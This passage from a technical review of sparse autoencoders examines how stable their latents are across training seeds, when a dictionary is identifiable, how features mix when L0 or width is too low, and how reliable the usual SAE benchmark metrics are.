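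Training more SAEs with different seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its written explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it fires, but the latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

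Agreement fell with wider dictionaries or more active latents, and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Leask and colleagues used L1 training and mostly narrower dictionaries, and compared only decoder directions. These differences probably explain much of the gap between 42% and 94%.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the difference between training methods more closely, using GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 latents. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a direction whose similarity to it is at least 0.7, and unstable if at most 5% do. The last column again adds the simple bound.

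| Training | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable | Bits from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% | 1,302 |
| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% | 1,911 |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% | 672 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% | 1,344 |

At similar sparsity, L1 training is less accurate but more stable. The second and third rows have nearly the same error. Of these two, the TopK SAE is much simpler by both L0 and description length, but its latents are less likely to reappear.

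Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, an earlier version of their paper on feature consistency, rank the methods the other way round. They also use the Hungarian algorithm, but report the average similarity of all matched pairs. On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs averaged 0.80 (which doesn't mean that 80% of latents are shared), and standard SAEs with an L1 penalty scored lower. They chose the settings with the best score for each method, and the standard SAE had more latents that rarely fired, which lowered its average. In the TopK SAE, the rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 and the most frequent 0.96. So the ranking seems to depend on the settings and on how much weight rare latents get.

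Two runs can agree poorly even when both recover the true features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 true features. The true features matched latents in each dictionary with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between two dictionaries was only 0.77. When there are more latents than features, several latents can fit one feature about equally well, and each run ends up with a different selection.

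Allowing too many active latents can almost eliminate agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each setting. The share of latents that were stable across all three seeds was 64% with 64 active latents, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. Most latents in the 256 setting hardly ever fired, but only about 16% of the remaining ones were stable.

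### Different axes for the same region

When a latent does not reappear in a new dictionary, the new dictionary may have lost the latent's information, or it may have divided the same region of activation space along different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 to find out which of these happens.

A latent reappeared in 75% of the other runs on average, but most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable ones fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable latents, and their written explanations mentioned substrings more than three times as often. Removing a sample of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Even with longer training, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

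Individual unstable latents did not recur across runs, but the space they covered did. The main axes of one run's unstable directions accounted for a second run's unstable directions nearly as well as the second run's own axes did. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A plane has many equally good sets of axes, like the circle that needed a block of latents.

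The real subspaces were much larger than a plane. The unstable directions had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, or 59% to 65% of the activation's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable directions. A subspace that large could contain many concepts, so finding it again in another run does not show that the SAEs agree on any particular concept. Gerasimov and colleagues present shared subspaces as one mechanism that can cause instability, and do not claim that it explains every unstable latent.

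Lim and colleagues found evidence against freely rotating axes as the general explanation. They measured how crowded each latent was by averaging its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Crowded latents recurred more often, although the researchers had expected them to be less stable because there are more ways to choose axes in a crowded region. To check whether crowding had simply led to more false matches, they compared when matched latents fired. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match in the other SAE and at most 0.03 for the second-best, so the matches were mostly genuine.

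Crowding also takes little compute to measure, since it requires only one trained SAE. In random pairs of one stable and one unstable latent, crowding identified the stable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone and 87% for a classifier using six such statistics. A researcher could use these statistics to flag doubtful latents without training more SAEs.

### Whether matched latents do the same thing

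All these comparisons depend mainly on directions, but two latents can have the same direction and fire on different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested the effect of removing latents, using three combinations of model, layer and width across two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each combination, Li trained five SAEs with an L1 penalty, sampled 128 latents from each and paired every sampled latent with its match in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs.

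For each pair, Li removed one latent's contribution from the layer and recorded the change in the model's final output, $\Delta$. He then restored the activation, removed the matched latent's contribution instead and recorded that change, $\Delta'$. The pair passed if

$$\frac{\sum \|\Delta' - \Delta\|^2}{\sum \|\Delta\|^2} \leq 0.25$$

where the sums run over 500 images that he had not used for training. A match that changes the output in exactly the same direction but by only half as much would just pass.

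| Model and layer | Width | L0, five seeds | Variance unexplained | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552–554 | 10.4–10.5% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 221–225 | 9.6% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76–77 | 4.5% | 70% |

None of the pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches, or when he matched latents to SAEs whose directions had stayed random during training, so chance does not explain the passes. A similarity above 0.7 did not guarantee a pass. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs that exceeded this threshold for both encoder and decoder failed. No pair below the threshold passed in any of the three combinations.

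Li also tried replacing each latent with several from the other SAE, in case one latent had split. Even a weighted sum over the whole dictionary raised the number of passes only slightly, from 304 to 345 at layer 6 of DINOv2. So someone who has learned to edit a model with one SAE often can't carry the edit over to another. The two SAEs may still share subspaces. They can match on everything that happens in a plane while neither can isolate the other's first axis, because their latents switch on and off at different points.

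### Nothing to choose between seeds

The table also shows that the simplicity criteria give little basis for choosing among the five SAEs in each row. They have almost the same error and L0, and their description lengths under the simple bound differ by only about 2%, even though up to 88% of the matched latents do different things. For TopK SAEs, L0 cannot distinguish seeds at all, because the researcher fixes it in advance.

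The entropy formula might separate seeds better because it depends on how often each latent fires, but no study appears to have measured description length across seeds. Even if one SAE out of 96 seeds had the shortest description, a 97th seed might produce one that is a few bits shorter and has a different set of unstable latents. A researcher would need some reason to think that those few bits reflected a better account of the network and not just a luckier training run.

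The differences between dictionaries may come from training. Paulo and Belrose point out that the loss has many local minima, and different seeds may lead to different ones. The criterion could then have a unique best dictionary that nobody has found. Several theorems give conditions under which the best dictionary is unique.

### When the dictionary is identifiable

A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it apart from trivial differences, such as the order of the latents. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem for exact reconstruction. Suppose two dictionaries of width $D$ both satisfy the spark condition for codes with up to $k$ active latents. Then there is a set of

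$$k \binom{D}{k}^2$$

codes whose activations determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of its directions. In their smallest experiment, with 16 latents and 3 active, this comes to 940,800 activations. They used only 50,000, and TopK SAEs still recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, so far fewer can be enough. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, the number exceeds $10^{360}$.

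The theorem also needs zero error, while the corresponding TopK SAE for GPT-2 leaves 11% of the variance unexplained. Nelson and colleagues allow for some error. They prove that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, if

1. both reconstruct almost every input to within a small error;
2. the restricted isometry property holds for the latents active on any two inputs taken together;
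3. for every latent, some pairs of inputs have that latent in common and no other, and any two latents can occur on separate inputs that have none in common; and
4. the values of the active latents vary independently enough to fill a region, instead of keeping fixed proportions.

The remaining difference shrinks to zero as the error does.

The theorem's third condition excludes dictionaries that contain both a parent feature and its child, which are among the dictionaries people most want. If "bird" fires only when "animal" does, any two inputs that share "bird" also share "animal". The fourth condition excludes features that have the same strength whenever they fire, such as the present-or-absent features in the French contract example.

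Lower error did not bring more stability in practice either. On Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues' SAE with the five-step encoder had the lowest error of the four designs they tested, but its dictionaries were the least similar across seeds (0.80, compared with 0.81 for a TopK SAE and 0.87 for the most stable design). They attribute this to the optimisation. The result is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees agreement only in the limit of small error, and an SAE that leaves a substantial error may be far from that limit.

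Two other results show how much the guarantee depends on assumptions about the features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the optimum is unique when the width equals the number of true features, their directions do not overlap positively, and sparsity is so extreme that an input almost never contains more than one feature. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) does not assume that the number of features is known. Its theorem limits how many features each input can contain and identifies the smallest set of features that meets its conditions. Choosing the smallest set applies parsimony to the whole dictionary, so the uniqueness comes partly from assuming that fewer features are better.

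### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations rather than a list of the features a network truly uses. Some evidence suggests that SAEs can remain useful even when their latents differ between runs. Nelson and colleagues compared four designs and found that the overlap between the latents active in two runs ranged from 38% to 63% depending on the design, yet all four identified known concepts with 90.6% to 90.9% accuracy.

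*PhysSAE* (2026) gives another example, from networks trained to solve physics equations. SAEs trained with different seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35, but the measured localisation of their latents' causal effects was stable across separately trained networks. The paper infers that this localisation is a property of the networks rather than of any one SAE. This seems plausible, and it suggests that a summary of many latents can be more reliable than the latents themselves.

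Song and colleagues reply that even a pragmatic decomposition is more valuable if its parts are stable. Labelling latents takes a lot of effort, and researchers can reuse the labels only if the same latents appear in the next SAE. Measuring stability also reveals the failure of automated scores that Bricken and colleagues found with shuffled weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the latents could still score highly, but hardly any were stable.

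But stability alone is a poor target because SAEs trained with different seeds can agree for reasons unrelated to the network they explain. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a method for raising agreement between seeds, attributes the apparent stability of another design, the archetypal SAE, to shared starting weights.

Combining runs is more promising. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a dictionary of the usual width from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But some of its latents became less stable during training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

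How much uniqueness matters depends on what the dictionary is used for. Steering a model towards French takes only one latent that works, and a researcher can test it directly. Showing that a model has no representation of some dangerous concept requires a complete dictionary. Searching one SAE can't show that the concept is absent, because about a third of the latents in each of Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs were missing from all the others.

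## Whether the best trade-off gives the right features

Comparing seeds can show that two dictionaries disagree, but not which one is right, because nobody has a list of a language model's features. Researchers know the right features when they generate artificial activations from features they chose. In these tests, an SAE with the wrong features can reconstruct the data better than one with the right features when too few latents can be active or the dictionary has too few latents, which is a problem for any criterion based on simplicity and error.

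### When L0 is too low

*Sparse but Wrong* begins with five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so an average input contains two. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly. The researchers then started an SAE at the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each took on part of the first feature. When the correlation was −0.4, they took on a negative amount of it. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature, because the two topics rarely occur together.

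A larger test used 50 features, with 11 present on an average input. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, also limited to 5 active latents, had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting error against L0, and would reject the correct dictionary based on such a plot. Mixing affected every latent at an L0 of 5, while at an L0 of 18 some latents were mixed but many were still correct.

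A case with two features shows why mixing pays. Suppose feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%, always at strength 1, and only one latent may be active. A latent that points exactly along feature 1 misses feature 2 whenever it is present, so the average error is 0.4. If the latent instead points along 0.6 of feature 1 plus 0.4 of feature 2, scaled to length one, its error is 0.308 when feature 1 is alone and 0.077 when both are present. The average is

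$$0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 = 0.154$$

This calculation, from *Sparse but Wrong*, keeps a second latent pointing along feature 2, where it never fires. If the second latent instead points along the sum of the two features, and the first latent points along feature 1, the error falls to zero. Each kind of input then has its own latent, as in absorption.

The paper also proves a version for any number of perpendicular features. Suppose an input contains features $i$ and $j$, but the latent for $i$ is active and the latent for $j$ is not. Tilting the latent for $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ towards $j$ recovers some of the missing feature and lowers the error in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The error added on other inputs grows only with $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt always lowers the overall error. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and training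 moves away from it even when it starts there.

### Looking for the right L0

The proof applies whenever some inputs contain more features than the SAE may use, even if the average L0 is right. Suppose half of all inputs contain one feature and half contain three. A TopK SAE with two active latents matches the average, but it has one latent too many for each input in the first half and one too few for each input in the second.

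BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between inputs while fixing the average. Another design makes the TopK rule differentiable, so training can learn a separate number for each input. Simple inputs can then use fewer latents than complex ones. But letting the number vary does not guarantee the right average, since the SAEs that mixed features at an L0 of 1.8 used BatchTopK.

To find the right average, *Sparse but Wrong* measures how similar the latents' directions are to one another:

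$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{D(D-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

If many latents take on part of the same feature, they become more similar and $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises. For example, two otherwise perpendicular latents that each have a component of 0.3 along a shared feature have a cosine similarity of 0.09. In the data with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. For an SAE with only 25 latents, it was lowest near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features in an input.

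The researchers then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers limited to a few latents also worked best near that L0. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100, so many may contain mixed latents. Increasing L0 late in training may not repair them. On the data with 50 features, an SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 did not fully recover.

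The method is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. For one layer of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values. At an L0 of 750 in another layer, some latents seemed to have become purer while others had become more mixed, so a single L0 may be too high for some latents and too low for others. The measure works best if the true features are nearly perpendicular. If a network's direction for birds overlaps with its direction for animals, $c_{\text{dec}}$ counts the overlap as mixing.

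*Sparse but Wrong* argues that description length can't choose L0 at a given width, because the procedure compares only SAEs with nearly equal error. This is true when the error tolerance is fixed, because the tolerance then determines L0. Also counting the bits needed to encode the residual would remove this limitation, but an L0 of 200 already takes about 3,154 bits per activation. Naming 200 of 32,768 latents takes about 1,754 bits, and their values take another 1,400 at 7 bits each. By the formula for normally distributed numbers, the same number of bits could encode all 2,304 entries of a Gemma activation without a dictionary and lose only 15% of the variance. Under this code, the SAE would have to leave less than 15% of the variance unexplained to compress the activation at all.

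### When the dictionary is too narrow

A dictionary that is too small causes similar mixing. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with a single latent on data with two perpendicular features. Ideally, the latent would represent only feature 1, but an SAE can reduce its error by hedging, which means adding some of feature 2 to the latent.

A short calculation predicts when this happens. Suppose the latent fires at strength 1 exactly when feature 1 is present, and the decoder's fixed offset can supply a constant amount of feature 2. The lowest error then comes from giving the latent the following amount of feature 2:

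$$P(2 \mid 1) - P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)$$

In words, this is how much more often feature 2 occurs with feature 1 than without it.

| Relation between the features | $P(2 \mid 1)$ | $P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)$ | Predicted amount | Result in the trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | No mixing |
| Feature 2 occurs only with feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | About a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1 |
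| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | Positive mixing, unless the L1 penalty is high |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative mixing |

In the independent case, the learned offset contained feature 2 at a strength of 0.2, matching the calculation. The offset probably also explains why the proof and the experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* disagree. The proof omits the offset and implies a positive tilt whenever two features compete for a place. In the experiments, the direction of the mixing matched the sign of the correlation, and uncorrelated features did not mix.

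Unlike absorption, hedging comes from the reconstruction error, requires only correlation between features, and gets worse in narrower dictionaries. Narrowing a dictionary to avoid absorption therefore increases hedging.

To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had been compensating for a missing feature, its direction should change once the feature has its own latent. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, compared with an SAE given the same extra training without new latents, and subtracted the movement along random directions. Hedging was much stronger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest width they tried.

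A single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents learned to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most fired on "rel", an attribute that web pages use for these and several other kinds of links. It had apparently contained part of the style-sheet feature.

Matryoshka SAEs are especially prone to hedging because their inner dictionaries are narrow. Chanin and colleagues reduced the weight on the inner dictionaries' errors so that hedging and absorption partly cancelled out. In a simulation with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave nearly correct latents. In Gemma, they weighted each dictionary about three quarters as heavily as the next larger one, which improved several benchmark scores. But one weight per dictionary can't balance the two effects for every parent and child, because the right balance depends on how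 often each feature occurs.

### A test with 16,384 known features

Small simulations may omit difficulties that matter in language models. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features vary in frequency, and some are correlated. About two thirds belong to trees in which a child feature can occur only with its parent and never with its siblings. An input contains 34 features on average.

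The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, which is fewer than the number of features, because this is probably also true of SAEs for language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match latents to true features and measure how similar their directions are. They also calculate an F1 score for how well each latent's firing predicts when its matched feature is present.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on both measures even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. SAEs that select latents by matching pursuit reconstructed the activations well but did not learn the true features, apparently because they used chance overlaps between directions to reduce the error. A criterion that penalizes reconstruction error would therefore count against Matryoshka SAEs, even though they found the features best.

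The data may favour Matryoshka SAEs, since many of the features are nested. The test also satisfies the assumption behind SAEs that an activation is a sum of a few feature directions. None of the five designs recovered the features perfectly even under these conditions, so there is little reason to expect perfect recovery in a language model.

### Polysemanticity as a third quantity

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that error and L0 need a third measure alongside them. For artificial data with true concept directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$, they define the polysemanticity of a dictionary with $m$ latents as

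$$P = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\right)$$

A latent that points along one concept adds nothing to the sum. A latent that points equally along two perpendicular concepts has a squared cosine of 0.5 with each, so it adds 0.5. A dictionary with one latent of each kind has $P = 0.25$.

The measure does not depend on whether a combination makes sense. A latent for French contracts scores the same as one that mixes French with baseball. It also does not penalize omissions or duplicates, so a dictionary in which every latent represents the same concept has a perfect score of 0.

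They then ask for the lowest L0 that any SAE can reach without exceeding an error $D_0$ or a polysemanticity $P_0$:

$$R^*(D_0, P_0) = \inf \{\, \text{L0} : \text{error} \leq D_0,\; P \leq P_0 \,\}$$

Their monotonicity theorem states that $R^*$ never rises when either limit is relaxed. Likewise, the lowest error at a given L0 never rises when the limit on polysemanticity is relaxed. Relaxing a limit keeps every SAE that was already allowed and may admit others, so the minimum can't go up.

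The theorem therefore shows only that purer latents can't improve the best achievable trade-off, not that they worsen it, because the minimum may stay the same. The proof also uses no property of $P$, so it would work for an arbitrary quantity, such as the number of latents whose labels begin with a vowel.

### Three concepts and two latents

To find out when mixing helps, Mencattini and colleagues turn to a simplified model with these assumptions:

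- The concepts have perpendicular directions of length one, and each is either present or absent.
- The encoder and decoder have no constant terms.
- In a dictionary of pure latents, the encoder and decoder use the same directions.
- Each latent's direction is a plain sum of one or more concepts, and a reconstruction contains each concept either fully or not at all.

Under these assumptions, the squared error is the number of concepts that the SAE omits or wrongly adds. Suppose there are three concepts, French ($i$), legal language ($j$) and sport ($k$), but the dictionary has room for only two latents, and both may be active at once. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that French and legal language are present without sport, and define the others in the same way:

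| Concepts present | Probability |
|---|---|
| French only, $p_i$ | 0.02 |
| Legal only, $p_j$ | 0.05 |
| Sport only, $p_k$ | 0.15 |
| French and legal, $p_{ij}$ | 0.10 |
| French and sport, $p_{ik}$ | 0.01 |
| Legal and sport, $p_{jk}$ | 0.01 |
| All three, $p_{ijk}$ | 0.02 |
| None | 0.64 |

French is the least common concept, so the best pure dictionary omits it and has latents for legal language and sport. It makes one error whenever French is present:

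$$p_i + p_{ij} + p_{ik} + p_{ijk} = 0.15$$

The mixed dictionary has one latent for French and legal language together and another for sport. It makes one error whenever exactly one of French and legal language is present:

$$p_i + p_j + p_{ik} + p_{jk} = 0.09$$

Subtracting the second error from the first shows that the mixed dictionary wins when

$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk}$$

Here the left side is 0.12 and the right side is 0.06. The mixed dictionary has the better trade-off when more than half of legal text is French.

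Mencattini and colleagues emphasise that this condition depends on how often concepts occur together, not on their correlation. The condition assumes no constant terms, which matters because in the single-latent experiments on hedging, the offset accounted for an independent feature and the latent did not mix it in. Correlation may therefore be the better guide for SAEs that have an offset.

They also trained TopK SAEs on 20 artificial concepts in six dimensions, too few for the concepts all to be perpendicular. Penalising mixing made the SAEs use more active latents or have a larger error, so the trade-off also occurs outside the exact model.

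### Whether description length avoids the mixture

Mencattini and colleagues measure rate by L0. Description length, calculated with the entropy formula, does not favor the pure dictionary in this example either. The table below adds two wider dictionaries that reconstruct every input exactly. $P$ is calculated from the decoder directions.

| Latents | $P$ | Error | L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
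| Legal; sport | 0 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 1.38 |
| French and legal together; sport | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 1.23 |
| French; legal; sport | 0 | 0 | 0.52 | 1.99 |
| French and legal together; French without legal; legal without French; sport | 0.125 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.75 |

With two latents, the mixed dictionary has a lower error, a lower L0 and a shorter description. If the error tolerance is between 0.09 and 0.15, only the mixed dictionary qualifies. At a looser tolerance, both dictionaries qualify, and the mixed one is chosen because its description is 0.15 bits shorter.

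This result depends on the joint latent firing only when both concepts are present, which requires a negative constant in the encoder. If the latent fires when either concept is present, the error is still 0.09, but L0 rises to 0.40 and the description length to 1.44 bits. The mixed dictionary is then selected only if the tolerance rules out the pure one.

A wider dictionary doesn't remove the preference for mixing. French and legal language occur together on 12% of inputs, more than four times as often as they would by chance, which is past the break-even point for a combined latent. The dictionary with four latents is therefore 0.24 bits shorter than the one with three pure latents, even though both are exact. (These totals again leave out the bits for the dictionary.)

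For the two pure dictionaries in the table, error and L0 add up to 0.52, the average number of concepts per input. Mencattini and colleagues prove that this holds for any pure dictionary in their model that activates latents only for concepts present in the input, with at most one latent per concept. Such a dictionary can reduce its error only by using more active latents. For both mixed dictionaries, the total is 0.40, because their joint latent accounts for two concepts at once.

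### Testing the benchmark metrics

Nobody can calculate $P$ for a language model, so researchers rely on indirect measures. SAEBench is a standard collection of them. Mencattini and colleagues use their theorem to test whether these measures track polysemanticity. They look at every pair of SAEs in which the first has a lower L0 or a lower error than the second, and is not higher on either. They expect the first SAE to be at least as polysemantic as the second, and count a violation when a measure ranks it as less polysemantic. A measure that ranked SAEs at random would have a violation rate of 0.5.

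| Metric | What it tests | TopK SAEs | ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic interpretation | Whether written labels predict when latents fire | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing latents affects one category but not others | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Absorption | Whether general latents fail to fire | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Splitting | Whether one concept needs several latents | 0.44 | 0.41 |
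| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents can identify a concept | 0.35 | 0.71 |

All these SAEs were for Gemma. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that no widely used metric clearly tracks polysemanticity, and that automatic interpretation, the most expensive metric, does worst.

The theorem does not support this test, because the theorem concerns the best possible SAE within each pair of limits on L0 and error, while the test compares trained SAEs, which may not be the best possible. Suppose SAE A has an L0 of 40, leaves 20% of the variance unexplained and has a true polysemanticity of 0.1, while SAE B has an L0 of 50, leaves 25% unexplained and has a true polysemanticity of 0.3. The test counts this as a violation, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. A is also within the limits of 50 and 25%, so the lowest polysemanticity possible within those limits is at most 0.1, and B is not the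 best SAE within them.

Not every pair is like this. In the example with three concepts, the mixed dictionary beats the pure one on L0 and error and is also more polysemantic, as the test requires. But this order is guaranteed only if the SAE with the worse L0 and error is at least as pure as any possible SAE that matches or beats it on both, and trained SAEs may not be. Poor training or a narrow dictionary could make one SAE worse than the other on all three measures. If that happened in nearly every pair, even the true value of $P$ would have a violation rate near 1.

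The theorem can't separate good metrics from bad ones. A test that followed it more closely would find the lowest value of a metric among all the SAEs that meet each pair of limits. Every metric would pass, even a random one, because relaxing the limits only adds SAEs to choose from. The rate of 0.89 shows that SAEs with a better trade-off usually also had better labels. This could mean that automatic interpretation fails to detect mixing, or that those SAEs really were easier to interpret.

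Artificial data allow a more direct check. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the data with 16,384 known features and compared their benchmark scores with how well they recovered those features. A metric called spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting latents can remove a classifier's bias, correlated negatively with true quality when it deleted many latents. In separate tests on Gemma, scores for targeted probe perturbation could fall as training progressed. That result weakens part of the evidence for rebalanced Matryoshka SAEs, since targeted probe perturbation was one of the scores that improved.

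The most reliable metric was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual five. The evidence for an L0 near 200 comes from a similar collection of over 100 tasks, so it is better supported than most benchmark results. Chanin couldn't test automatic interpretation in this way because artificial features have no text to describe. Automatic interpretation scores may still measure the wrong thing, even though they varied little when repeated on the same SAE (mean 0.839, standard deviation 0.004).

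Small differences between SAEs are harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably separated the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. When standard sparse probing was limited to one latent, a different variant scored best for each seed.
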